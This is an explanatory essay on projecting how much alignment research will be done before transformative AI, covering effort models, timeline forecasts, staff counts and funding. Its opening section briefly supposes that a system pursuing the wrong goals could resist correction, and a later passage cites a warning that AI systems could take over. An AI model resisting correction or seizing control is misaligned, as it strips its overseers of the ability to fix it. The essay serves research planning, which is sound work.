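# Projecting the growth of alignment research effort before transformative AI

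## What a projection of alignment effort has to assume

Alignment research is technical work meant to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. Some researchers study how people can supervise a system that knows more than they do, perhaps by using other AI systems to help judge its output. Others examine trained models to find out what they are computing, or develop theory. Most funders use the label "AI safety", which is usually broader and can include work on security and misuse, and the training of newcomers.

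Transformative AI is AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. Its arrival sets a deadline for alignment research, because the methods have to exist before the system does. Engineers can usually find and repair faults in ordinary software after release. They might not get that chance with a system that outperforms them at most tasks, since one that pursued the wrong goals could also be good at resisting correction.

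Whether alignment will be solved in time depends on how much work the problem takes, how much work people will do, and when transformative AI arrives. The amount of work people will do is the easiest of these to leave unstated, but anyone who predicts whether alignment will be solved in time has assumed something about how that amount will change.

### Effort done and effort required

The effort rate is the amount of alignment work that people do in a year. The usual units are dollars or researcher-years, one researcher-year being one person working full time for a year (or several part-timers who add up to one). Cumulative effort is all the work up to a given date. If C₀ is the effort so far and e₁, e₂ and so on are the effort rates in the coming years, then cumulative effort at a date T years from now is

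C(T) = C₀ + e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T

If a field has accumulated 500 researcher-years of work and employs 100 researchers for each of the next four years, its total will reach 900 researcher-years. If the effort rate changes continuously, the same calculation uses an integral instead of a sum.

C₀ is harder to estimate than it looks because research goes out of date. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models when funders should spend their money. It measures research in "quality-adjusted relevant effort units", which give an expert's hour more weight than a novice's and exclude work that no longer applies. Cook and Corlouer guessed that if artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do what people can across the board) did not arrive until 2050, somewhere between 1 and 30 per cent of the research on 2022's language models would still be useful.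 An error of that size matters a good deal if the deadline is close, but hardly matters if most of the work is still to be done.

Required effort, D, is the cumulative effort at which alignment would be solved well enough. Nobody knows D, and the standard way to handle this comes from *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, a Global Priorities Project essay about one-off research problems such as fusion power or the Goldbach conjecture. In the essay's model, a problem is solved once cumulative effort reaches D, and not before. The model represents uncertainty about D as a probability distribution, which is very wide for these problems. As a rough test, no tenfold range of difficulty should hold more than about 30 per cent of the probability.

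For such cases the essay recommends a crude approximation, in which D is equally likely to fall in any doubling between a lowest plausible value x and a highest plausible value y. The chance of success by the time cumulative effort reaches z is then

log(z/x) / log(y/x)

If x is 1,000 researcher-years and y is a million, figures chosen only for easy arithmetic, each doubling of cumulative effort adds ten percentage points to the probability of a solution, whether from 2,000 to 4,000 or from 200,000 to 400,000. If the field reaches 10,000 researcher-years without a solution, the values below 10,000 drop out, the probabilities of the rest scale up, and each further doubling adds 15 points.

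The formula assumes that the problem has a solution, although one can multiply the result by the probability that it does. It also uses a threshold, which gives no value to half-finished alignment research even though such research may be worth something. The essay's author conceded to a commenter that all-or-nothing success is not always a good description. Cook and Corlouer used an S-shaped curve instead. In their middle case, the chance of a good outcome was 10 per cent if AGI had arrived that same year, and it rose with further research and further influence over AI developers, steeply in the middle of the curve and slowly at the ends. The two approaches differ most clearly for small fields. If each doubling is worth the same, the first few hundred researcher-years add more than any later few hundred, whereas on an S-shaped curve a small field may gain almost nothing until it nears the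 steep part.

The completion probability is the chance that C(T) reaches D before transformative AI arrives. Because the arrival date T is also uncertain, one calculates this chance for each possible date, multiplies it by the probability of that date, and adds the results. Using a single best-guess date is simpler but leaves out the early arrivals, which account for most of the risk of running out of time.

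### Three paths to the same total

A trajectory is the assumed path of the effort rate from now until the deadline. Three trajectories, each with a precedent in the literature, are worth distinguishing.

The effort rate might keep growing exponentially, by about the same percentage every year. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, based one of two models on this assumption, reasoning that existing work attracts attention, which attracts more workers, but called it "probably unrealistic" to suppose that such growth lasts until the solution is needed.

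Alignment effort might flatten. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Ord expected recruitment to a cause to grow at double-digit rates until the people who are easiest to reach have joined, and then to level off.

Alignment research effort might instead jump shortly before transformative AI arrives. Cook and Corlouer allowed for a "fire alarm", after which funders know how far away AGI is and spend part of their remaining money on last-minute work.

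A sketch with round numbers shows how much the paths can differ even when the formula does not distinguish between them. The level path represents growth that has already flattened.

| Path over ten years | Researchers in year 1 | Researchers in year 10 | Researcher-years after 5 years | Researcher-years after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 100 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Growth of 47.4% a year | 10 | 328 | 126 | 1,000 |
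| Late surge | 10 | 910 | 50 | 1,000 |

If a researcher-year is a researcher-year, the rows are equally good. What would make them unequal?

One consideration that favours the surge is what Ord called nearsightedness. People working long before a threat arrives cannot tell what form it will take, so they may work on the wrong version of it, or on something that others would have solved anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done decades early has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. The 910 people in year ten would at least be studying something close to the real system.

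Most of the other considerations favor earlier work. Early work can correct a field's direction before many people have committed to the wrong one. It can also train and recruit later workers, and Ord guessed that an hour of early movement building might produce a hundred hours of later work. In the surge row, 900 newcomers join ten experienced people at once, which is ninety newcomers for each experienced person. Crowding is also a problem if doubling the number of people working in a given year less than doubles that year's progress.

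Another factor is serial work, whose steps must be done in order. Ord compared it to building a skyscraper, where nobody can build the fifth storey before the fourth. If alignment research is mostly like that, one year with many researchers cannot replace ten years with fewer. But Ord was least certain about this factor, noting that examples from business seemed to involve delays of a couple of years at most.

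Ord concluded in 2014 that people should build up the field first and leave most of the specific research for later decades. He relied on an expert survey whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers. An earlier date would weaken the case for delaying specific research, because people see a near threat more clearly, and the case for building the field first, because recruitment would have less time to produce results.

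### Growth by the calendar and growth by the deadline

The ten-year sketch fixes the arrival date in advance. If transformative AI came after eight years instead, the level path would have produced 800 researcher-years, and the growing path only about 450, because it loses its two largest years. The surge path would have produced 980 if people saw the deadline coming and the jump took place in year eight, but only 80 if they were still expecting year ten.

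Growth in alignment effort can be driven by the calendar or by the deadline. Calendar-driven growth continues at a fixed percentage a year regardless of when transformative AI arrives, so an earlier arrival always means less work done. Deadline-driven growth depends on the time remaining, so it shifts with the arrival date. This gives some protection against early arrival, but only if the field can tell how much time remains. A projection that includes a late surge therefore contains a second forecast, usually unstated, about the warning period, which is the time between general recognition that transformative AI is near and its arrival.

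People have disagreed about this for a while, though not in these terms. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute how much more total work AI safety would receive if human-level AI arrived in 20 to 70 years rather than within 20. Five answered without discussing it first, and their estimates were 1.4, 5, 10, 20 and 30 times as much. An estimate like 30 is natural for someone who expects the work to grow steadily over calendar time. The estimate of 1.4 makes more sense if most of the work happens shortly before human-level AI arrives, whenever that is, though the estimates came without reasons and there are other ways to arrive at 1.4.

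Actual growth is partly a response to the deadline and partly independent of it. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), a statement from a large philanthropic funder, gives as its first reason for spending more that many experts now expect transformative AI sooner, potentially within a few years. This deadline-driven growth is already under way. The second reason is a possible wave of new philanthropic money, which the funder wants organisations to be ready for. That money could arrive whether or not the deadline had moved. The funder also says money now is worth more than money in two years, because organisations need time to hire and expand. This limits how late a surge can start.

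The mixture makes past growth hard to interpret. If a field grew by 30 per cent a year while expected arrival dates drew nearer, its record would fit a steady calendar trend and the first stage of a surge equally well. A steady trend would continue at 30 per cent, whereas a surge should speed up as the deadline approaches and might stall if forecasters came to think that AI was further off.

### How far away the deadline is

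Forecasts made in 2026 differ by more than twenty years. They also differ in what they forecast, and few use the industrial-revolution standard.

The late end comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of AI experts and superforecasters (forecasters with strong track records) taken in April and May. The survey defines AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.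 On a question closer to transformative AI, experts gave an average 35 per cent chance that by 2040 AI's impact would be at least in the class of agriculture, one step above electricity on the survey's scale.

At the early end, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November that they all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. They were reacting to an estimate by the evaluation group METR that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collected other revisions from the same weeks, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's new forecast of superintelligence by 2030 and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's warning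 that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months.

METR also put a 35 to 65 per cent chance on AI matching top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objected that METR's finding concerns only AI research, and that automating AI research is not the same as transforming the world. Tadepalli added that people who expect a long wait usually think the bottleneck is elsewhere, for instance in collecting data from other kinds of work. The objection is sound, but it only removes a reason to expect an early date and doesn't supply one to expect a late date.

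The late forecasts have a poor recent record, however. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, though AI experts had underestimated it too. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and Todd writes that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. These misses are a reason to move the 2050 median somewhat earlier, but they concern what AI can do in tests and research, and Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on output and employment so far.

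Forecast dates also change quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months. Since *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's forecasts have assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown would push the deadline back. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that there isn't enough evidence to pin the date down and that plans should allow for the whole range of possible dates.

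Which assumptions about effort matter most depends on when transformative AI is expected. Suppose 100 people work on alignment at the end of 2026. By the end of 2027 they will have added about 100 researcher-years if their number stays level, and only slightly more if it grows by 25 per cent a year. By the end of 2050 the total will be 2,400 researcher-years with level numbers and about 84,000 with growth, which is 35 times as much. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2027 can therefore almost ignore the choice between continued growth and levelling off. For them, it matters more whether a surge in effort could start, and do any good, within months.

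## How many people work on alignment, and how fast the number has grown

Nobody keeps an official register of alignment researchers. The most detailed estimates come from two blog posts by Stephen McAleese, who listed organisations in the field and estimated how many people worked at each.

Both posts count AI safety staff, a wider group than alignment researchers. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) defines AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, which leaves out subjects such as bias and the safety of self-driving cars. Technical staff do machine-learning or conceptual research, while non-technical staff work on policy, governance or the state of the field.

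### The counts of 2022 and 2025

For the 2022 count, McAleese checked organisations' staff pages and LinkedIn, asked employees, and collected authors' names from publications. He counted 277 technical and 86 non-technical researchers in full-time equivalents, which he rounded to 300 and 100. Eighty of the 277 were independent researchers, students and trainees who did not belong to any listed organisation but had posted on the Alignment Forum, a research discussion site, in the previous six months.

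McAleese gave a range of 99 to 558 for the technical total, calculated by adding up the low estimates for each organisation and then the high ones. This range is too wide if the errors in those estimates are unrelated, because some would cancel out, but not if the definition is wrong, because that would affect every organisation's estimate at once.

McAleese collected other estimates from the time, which were lower. One 2022 forum post put the number of full-time technical researchers at 100 to 200, and another put it at about 150. Todd counted about ten groups of about ten people, or about 100 in all, up from roughly 30 in 2017.

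By September 2025 the number of technical staff had about doubled. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) found 604 technical staff at 67 active organisations, and about 500 non-technical staff at 49. The largest technical teams were at the UK's AI Security Institute (50 people), Anthropic (40), METR (31), Google DeepMind (30) and Apart Research (30). An exponential curve fitted to the technical staff numbers since 2010 grew by 21 per cent a year, compared with 28 per cent for the curve in the 2022 post.

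A straight line fitted the non-technical headcount well, and McAleese described its growth as roughly 30 per cent a year. That figure can only be an average, because linear growth adds the same number of people every year, so the percentage growth falls over time.

### Reconstructing the past from founding dates

The drop from 28 to 21 per cent could come entirely from a change in method rather than a slowdown. McAleese knew when each organisation started and how many people worked there at the time of the count, but not how many had worked there in between. To estimate the earlier points on each curve, McAleese had to assume how organisations grow.

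In 2022 McAleese assumed that an organisation's staff had grown linearly from zero at its founding. The 2025 estimate instead uses each organisation's 2025 staff count for every year since its founding. Google DeepMind was founded in 2010 and had 30 technical safety staff in 2025, so the 2025 method counts 30 in 2010 too. The 2022 method would count none in 2010 and ten in 2015.

Applying both rules to the 2025 list shows how much they matter:

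| | Present staff in every year | Straight line from zero |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff in 2015 | 56 | about 22 |
| Technical staff in 2022 | 386 | about 130 |
| Technical staff in 2025 | 604 | 604 |
| Growth per year, 2015 to 2025 | 27% | 39% |
| Researcher-years, 2010 to 2025 | about 3,300 | about 1,700 |

The newer rule makes the early years too high, which flattens the curve. A reader who remembered the field in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people were doing this kind of research then, and McAleese agreed that the newer rule's figure was too high. The older rule makes recent years too low. Sixty per cent of the 604 people work at organisations that started in 2022 or later, and a straight line from zero gives such organisations almost nobody in their first year, even if they opened with a full team. McAleese's 2022 count of 277 people falls between the two reconstructions.

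The last row is an estimate of C₀, the effort already done, for technical AI safety as a whole. The totals under the two rules differ by about a factor of two. Under either rule, the total is small and the work is recent. By the higher estimate, half of the work since 2010 took place from 2023 through 2025.

### Growth between the two counts

Comparing the two counts directly avoids the founding-date problem, but the criteria changed between them. Depending on what one compares, growth from 2022 to 2025 was anywhere from 16 to 45 per cent a year:

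| What is compared | 2022 | 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff, rounded | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Technical staff, as counted | 277 | 604 | 30% |
| Technical staff at listed organisations only | 197 | 604 | 45% |
| Technical staff on the 2025 list, with 2022 reconstructed from founding dates | 386 | 604 | 16% |
| Technical and non-technical staff, rounded | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

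The 45 per cent figure leaves out the 80 unaffiliated people counted in 2022, because the 2025 list names a few individuals but makes no general allowance for independents and students. This makes the comparison fairer in one respect, but some of the apparent growth still comes from McAleese finding groups that already existed. About 140 of the people on the 2025 list work at groups that existed in 2022 but were not named in the earlier count. The Stanford Center for AI Safety, for instance, dates from 2018 and has 20 people on the newer list.

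The 16 per cent figure removes that effect by using a single list for both years, but it is too low because it is calculated as if organisations never grow after they start. The 45 per cent figure is probably too high, so between 25 and 30 per cent a year is a reasonable central estimate for growth in technical staff.

Todd estimated that the field grew from 30 people in 2017 to 100 in 2022, or 27 per cent a year. McAleese's estimate for 2022 is almost three times as large, but the two growth rates are nearly the same. This suggests that how strictly one counts affects the estimated growth rate less than the estimated size of the field, at least when the standard stays the same from year to year.

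The growth rate in McAleese's 2022 forecast has also held up fairly well. The fitted curve implied 484 technical staff in 2025, 20 per cent below the 604 counted, mostly because it started too low. It passed through about 230 in 2022, when the count was 277. At the curve's growth rate of 28 per cent a year, 277 would have become 581 by 2025. That is close to the actual count, although the change in criteria means the match could be partly luck.

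The combined total grew faster, at 40 per cent a year, because the number of non-technical staff rose from about 100 to about 500. The non-technical figures are the weakest part of the data. The largest non-technical entry in 2025 is the European AI Office, a regulator set up in 2024, with 50 people. A projection of alignment research is better without the non-technical staff.

### People the lists miss and people they shouldn't include

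Ben, a commenter from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, argued that McAleese had estimated only the number of people at AI safety organisations. Many researchers, especially in universities, work almost entirely on AI safety without using the label or belonging to such an organisation. Ben also noted that many Chinese groups were missing, including some that do call their work AI safety. The technical list has one research group in China, at Peking University.

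McAleese accepted that the count was a proxy and considered adding an "other" category. Some of the gaps come from the method. McAleese found organisations with Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, and estimated staff from their websites, which makes it hard to find a university group that never mentions AI safety on its website. McAleese had suspected a similar gap in 2024, guessing in reply to a question from Vaipan, an Effective Altruism Forum user, that academic safety work had grown faster than the new organisations had. If so, a list of organisations understates the growth rate as well as the level.

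Even the figures for well-known organisations are rough. The 2022 count first listed 30 people at Ben's centre, then 25 after comments from readers. The 2025 count listed ten, but Ben estimated 18. The centre shrank by 60 per cent in three years according to the two counts, or by 28 per cent if Ben's estimate replaces the 2025 figure.

Overcounts are more common among non-technical organisations. Sean, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, said that the centre covers a broad range of ethics and humanities topics and that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on the risks of transformative AI. McAleese replied that the figures were guesses about what fraction of each organisation's staff focused on safety, and offered to lower this one. The centre had four people on the list in 2022, so counting about six instead of 25 would reduce its apparent growth from sixfold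 to an unremarkable increase.

Ben thought the count left out more people than it wrongly included. That seems right for technical research, because the count omits whole categories of people and wrongly includes a few staff at each organisation.

### What publication counts add

Publications can show whether many researchers work outside the listed organisations. For *Still a drop in the bucket*, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, trained a machine-learning model to find articles on AI safety. Its definition was deliberately broad and included security and related concerns. The model found about 45,000 articles with English titles and abstracts from 2018 to 2023. The yearly number rose by 312 per cent over that period, or 33 per cent a year. AI research as a whole was growing too, so safety still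 accounted for only about 2 per cent of it.

The 33 per cent annual growth in articles is close to the central estimate for staff, but the two measures mostly cover different people. McAleese's 277 researchers would each have had to write more than 160 articles to produce all 45,000, so nearly all the articles must come from people McAleese didn't count. ETO's definition is so broad that many of these people are outside the group McAleese meant to include.

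A company can employ many alignment researchers and publish few academic articles, or publish many safety articles that have little to do with alignment. The ten companies with the most articles on ETO's *AI safety* page, which covers 2019 to 2024, include IBM, Tencent and the car-parts maker Robert Bosch, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic.

The same data do support Ben's objection about China. Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences rank second and third in the world by number of articles, behind Carnegie Mellon and ahead of MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. From 2019 to 2024, the number of articles by authors at Chinese organisations rose by 365 per cent (about 36 per cent a year), compared with 66 per cent (about 11 per cent a year) for authors at American ones. The data leave out articles published only in Chinese, so China's real total is higher.

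Even if only a small fraction of this work concerns alignment, a list of mostly American and British organisations leaves out some of the faster-growing part of the field. It is impossible to work out how much is left out from ETO's figures, because they don't separate alignment from the rest.

### Company safety teams and the growth of capabilities staff

Leading AI companies have the most capable models and employ some of the field's best-known researchers, so their safety teams matter more than their numbers suggest. They are also hard to count from outside. McAleese's figures for technical safety staff at the three largest are:

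| Company | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 20 | 30 |
| OpenAI | 20 | 15 |
| Anthropic | 15 | 40 |
| Total | 55 | 85 |

This is growth of 16 per cent a year. Readers thought the 2025 figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were too small, and McAleese agreed that they might be, because the count included only teams that seemed to work on safety full time. It would leave out, for example, an engineer who spends a third of each week training a model to be honest.

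The companies themselves have grown far faster. Anthropic went from 85 employees to 300 during 2023, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. It had about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), so its headcount nearly tripled each year on average. OpenAI had 770 employees in late 2023 and about 4,500 when it made a plan to reach 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors*.

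Comparing the safety figures with total staff numbers gives another reason to doubt the safety figures. In 2022 McAleese estimated that Anthropic had 15 technical safety researchers. The company had 85 employees at the start of 2023, so this was about one employee in six. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* estimates that Anthropic's staff grows 2.4-fold a year. Working back from 5,300 at that rate, the company would have had about 2,200 employees in September 2025, and 40 safety researchers would have been fewer than one in fifty. The share may well have fallen as the company hired for other work, but such a steep fall suggests the 40 is also too low. Doubling the 2025 figures for all three companies would add 85 people to the field, or 14 per cent.

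For comparison with capabilities research, meaning work to make AI systems more powerful, the companies' figures give only total staff, which includes lawyers, recruiters and salespeople. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* estimates that staff grew twofold a year at OpenAI and 1.4-fold at DeepMind. Staff numbers that the research group Epoch AI collects from media reports imply growth of 1.7-fold a year at OpenAI and threefold at Anthropic.

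Part of this is growth in sales. Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs rose from 17 to 31 per cent of Anthropic's open positions within about a year, and from 18 to 28 per cent of OpenAI's. But sales growth doesn't explain the whole gap. Even if Anthropic's whole workforce had shifted towards sales as much as its job adverts did, total growth of 2.4-fold would mean that the number of people outside sales still doubled in a year. This assumption overstates the shift, because adverts change faster than a workforce.

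So the number of capabilities staff at the leading companies has probably grown several times faster than the number of technical safety staff, even if the safety counts are fairly inaccurate. This affects the deadline more than the amount of alignment work, since more capabilities research should bring transformative AI sooner. Alignment researchers also have more new systems to study each year, with only modestly more people to study them.

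### Who counts as an alignment researcher

All these figures are for AI safety, and in 2026 a public argument broke out over how much of that work is alignment research. Nguyen and Barnett (2026) claimed in the title of *PSA*, posted on 12 June, that almost nobody was working on alignment. They used "alignment" to mean making sure that superintelligent AI systems have human values or follow human instructions. The exceptions they named were the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical group pursuing an idea of Paul Christiano's; a newly announced organisation called Sequent; and some scattered people at universities or working independently. They wrote that most of the field does less direct work, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, assessing risks or shaping policy.

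Nguyen and Barnett wrote the post after talking to someone who assumed that a large share of the safety community worked on alignment. They weren't complaining, and neither of them works on alignment. They later called the original title unnecessarily provocative and narrowed it to people "directly working on superintelligent alignment". They also added parts of Google DeepMind to the list in *PSA*.

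A long reply, apparently by Christiano, estimated that "a few hundred people" work directly on alignment. It counted research on supervising systems that outperform their supervisors, how training generalises to new situations, the inner workings of models, and provoking bad behaviour in order to study it. Christiano granted that incremental improvements get much more investment than methods meant to work at any level of capability, and said ARC was doing some of the most promising work on such methods. His broad count is more persuasive because he had good reason to favour a narrower one limited to those methods.

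The narrow definition rests on the belief, explained by another commenter, that what works on current models may reveal little about superintelligent ones, and that researchers who want results today will be drawn to methods that work only because the model is weak. If that's right, most of the few hundred are working on a different problem. Christiano thinks many of today's techniques and lessons will carry over, but accepts a real chance that they will break down when AI progress becomes very fast.

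The narrow definition is also hard to apply consistently. One commenter asked why the list included Google DeepMind's work on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge an answer. The commenter argued that debate clearly would not work at every level of capability either. They distinguished methods that would work for any system from methods that would work for the earliest superintelligent systems, which could then help align their successors. Finding the second kind might be much easier, and many more people could claim to be working on it.

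The definition used here, which covers current AI systems as well as superintelligent ones, is on Christiano's side of the argument. McAleese's 2025 list, sorted by the research category given for each organisation, shows what each choice would do to the numbers. The 2022 figures assume, as McAleese did, that organisations have always had their present staff:

| Definition | 2022 | 2025 | Growth per year |
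|---|---|---|---|
| Theory and the foundations of agency only | 21 | 12 | −17% |
| Technical staff, without evaluations, security, forecasting and lock-in risk | 378 | 476 | 8% |
| All technical staff | 386 | 604 | 16% |

The growth rates are too low for the reason given earlier, but the differences between the rows are informative. The narrowest group shrank, mainly because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field, stopped doing technical research in 2024. The middle group, whose size fits Christiano's "few hundred", grew half as fast as the whole list. The difference is mostly due to METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, three organisations that evaluate models. The list dates all three from 2023, and together they employ 100 people.

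A projection can use any of these rows as long as its estimate of required effort covers the same kind of work. Someone who counts only the 12 theorists needs an estimate of how many researcher-years of theory the problem takes. Comparing those 12 people with an estimate of the effort required from the whole field would understate the effort rate about fiftyfold.

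## How much money supports the work, and how fast it has grown

The latest staff count is from September 2025, so it doesn't cover a year in which funding for AI safety grew much faster than staff numbers have at any point on record. The clearest figures come from the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, which committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it expected to pass $1 billion for the year, nearly three times the 2025 total. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

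Part of the rise comes from faster decisions, in addition to shorter timelines and the expected wave of new donors. Coefficient Giving shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs the approval of only one person besides the main investigator. It approved $10 million for an institute led by Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, 12 days after the first conversation. A funder can remove a delay only once, which is a reason not to project the 2026 growth rate far forward.

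### The rest of the field

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November by a platform for public grants, lists 13 funders. Its figures add up to about $0.57 billion for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026, all in millions of dollars here:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the 2026 figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | The funder's own forecast |
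| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | A target on a hiring page, since removed |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | A maximum for all the funder's causes |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | 100 | A plan in a job advert |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Published recommendations |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 | Mixed |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | |

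Most of the 2026 column is plans and guesses. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience". By November it had not published a list of them. Longview now says only that 2026 will be "substantially bigger" than 2025.

More cautious figures lower the 2026 total to $1.54 billion, which is still 2.7 times the 2025 figure. In this estimate, the OpenAI Foundation gives $130 million, Longview repeats its 2025 total, and Astralis stops at the $60 million it had raised by August. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, one of the smaller funders, gives the $25 million in Manifund's grant database instead of the $40 million in the bulletin.

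Even Coefficient Giving's billion is hard to trace. Its public grant lists showed about $287 million for 2026 when Manifund checked them. They left out the Tsimerman grant and two much larger ones, to Resolution and Redwood Research, which together add about $240 million. The listed and omitted grants make up a little over half of the billion. Much of the rest is probably missing because Coefficient Giving often lists grants months after making them.

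Manifund also warns that some money is counted twice, for instance when Coefficient Giving funds the training organisation BlueDot Impact and BlueDot makes its own grants. The known cases are too small to change the total much.

Not every funder grew. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024 and $1.2 million in 2025, then closed. The Navigation Fund announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but that money seems never to have materialised, which is a reason to discount announced plans. Still, each of these losses is far smaller than the increase at Coefficient Giving.

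### Commitments and yearly spending

The effort rate depends on what organisations spend in a given year, but funders often commit money over several years. Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical research lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, only $108 million is certain. The other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the research needs.

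Funders can announce much more money than they have paid out. Manifund cites a September report that the OpenAI Foundation had announced $815 million across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million.

Spreading Coefficient Giving's commitments evenly over the years after each grant shows what this does to growth. The figures below, in millions of dollars, assume that commitments stay at $1 billion a year after 2026, and that every grant starts paying out in the year of its approval:

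| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments | 351 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Spending if grants last two years | 260 | 676 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Spending if grants last three years | – | 506 | 784 | 1,000 |

On these assumptions, grantees spend between half and two-thirds of the headline figure of one billion in 2026, and their spending keeps rising for a year or two after commitments stop growing. A projection that uses commitments to measure the rate of effort will therefore show the increase too early, and may also miss later growth that funders have already paid for.

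### Why dollars grow faster than staff

Dividing the 2025 total of $566 million by the roughly 1,100 AI safety staff counted that year gives about $510,000 a person. If staff numbers grew by 40 per cent in 2026, as the combined total did on average from 2022 to 2025, the 2026 figure would be $1.2 million a person. This measure is crude, because donors don't pay the people who work at AI companies or government institutes. But the increase is large enough to need explaining, and multi-year grants explain only part of it.

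Some of the money goes to higher pay. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to ask for higher salaries to compete for staff, and Resolution pays well above usual nonprofit and university salaries, though it won't match the shares that leading AI companies offer. Higher pay for people already in the field adds no researcher-years, but it adds some if it draws in people who would otherwise have built more capable AI. Coefficient Giving is also trying to persuade staff at leading AI companies to start safety projects.

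Another part of the money goes to computing. Resolution plans to buy processor time for small and medium-sized experiments, and to pay for AI models that do some of the theoretical reasoning. A staff count leaves out the work these models do, so if that work is useful, total effort is growing faster than the number of researchers.

Hiring also takes time. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, a January 2026 announcement from a research nonprofit in Berkeley, describes a plan to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 over the following year. The money also has to cover a new governance team, more than 20 fellows a year and a larger events programme. BlueDot expects to grow from 20 people to about 50 in a year. Both organisations have just received large grants, so the field as a whole is probably growing more slowly.

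The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has a longer series of annual giving figures than most funders. It gave $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025, and expects to give $64 million in 2026. At that level, its giving will have grown about 25 per cent a year since 2023, close to the growth rate for technical staff. But nearly all the increase in 2026 came from a second donor, Dustin Moskovitz, who was already the field's largest donor. Tallinn's share of the main 2026 round was $34 million, about what the fund gave in 2025.

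### How much of the money is for alignment

Most of these totals cover much more than alignment research. Epoch AI's grant, for example, pays for benchmarks, data and economic research. Macroscopic funds work on misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. Astralis focuses on governance and international cooperation.

The OpenAI Foundation spreads its money even more widely. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Wojciech Zaremba, who runs the Foundation's AI resilience programme, lists four areas for the first grants: biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. Only model safety includes alignment. It would get about $33 million of the $130 million if the four areas received equal amounts, though nobody has announced such a split. The Foundation has published details of grants for other work. In September, for example, *Public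 Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced $125 million for health data.

The grants to Resolution, Redwood and Tsimerman's institute mainly pay for technical research and together come to about a quarter of Coefficient Giving's expected billion. Technical research's true share is probably higher, because that sum omits many smaller technical grants. The Resolution grant counts as alignment funding even under Nguyen and Barnett's narrow definition, since Resolution is the new name of Sequent, one of the few groups they listed. This grant is nearly half as large as everything Coefficient Giving committed to its AI safety portfolio in 2025.

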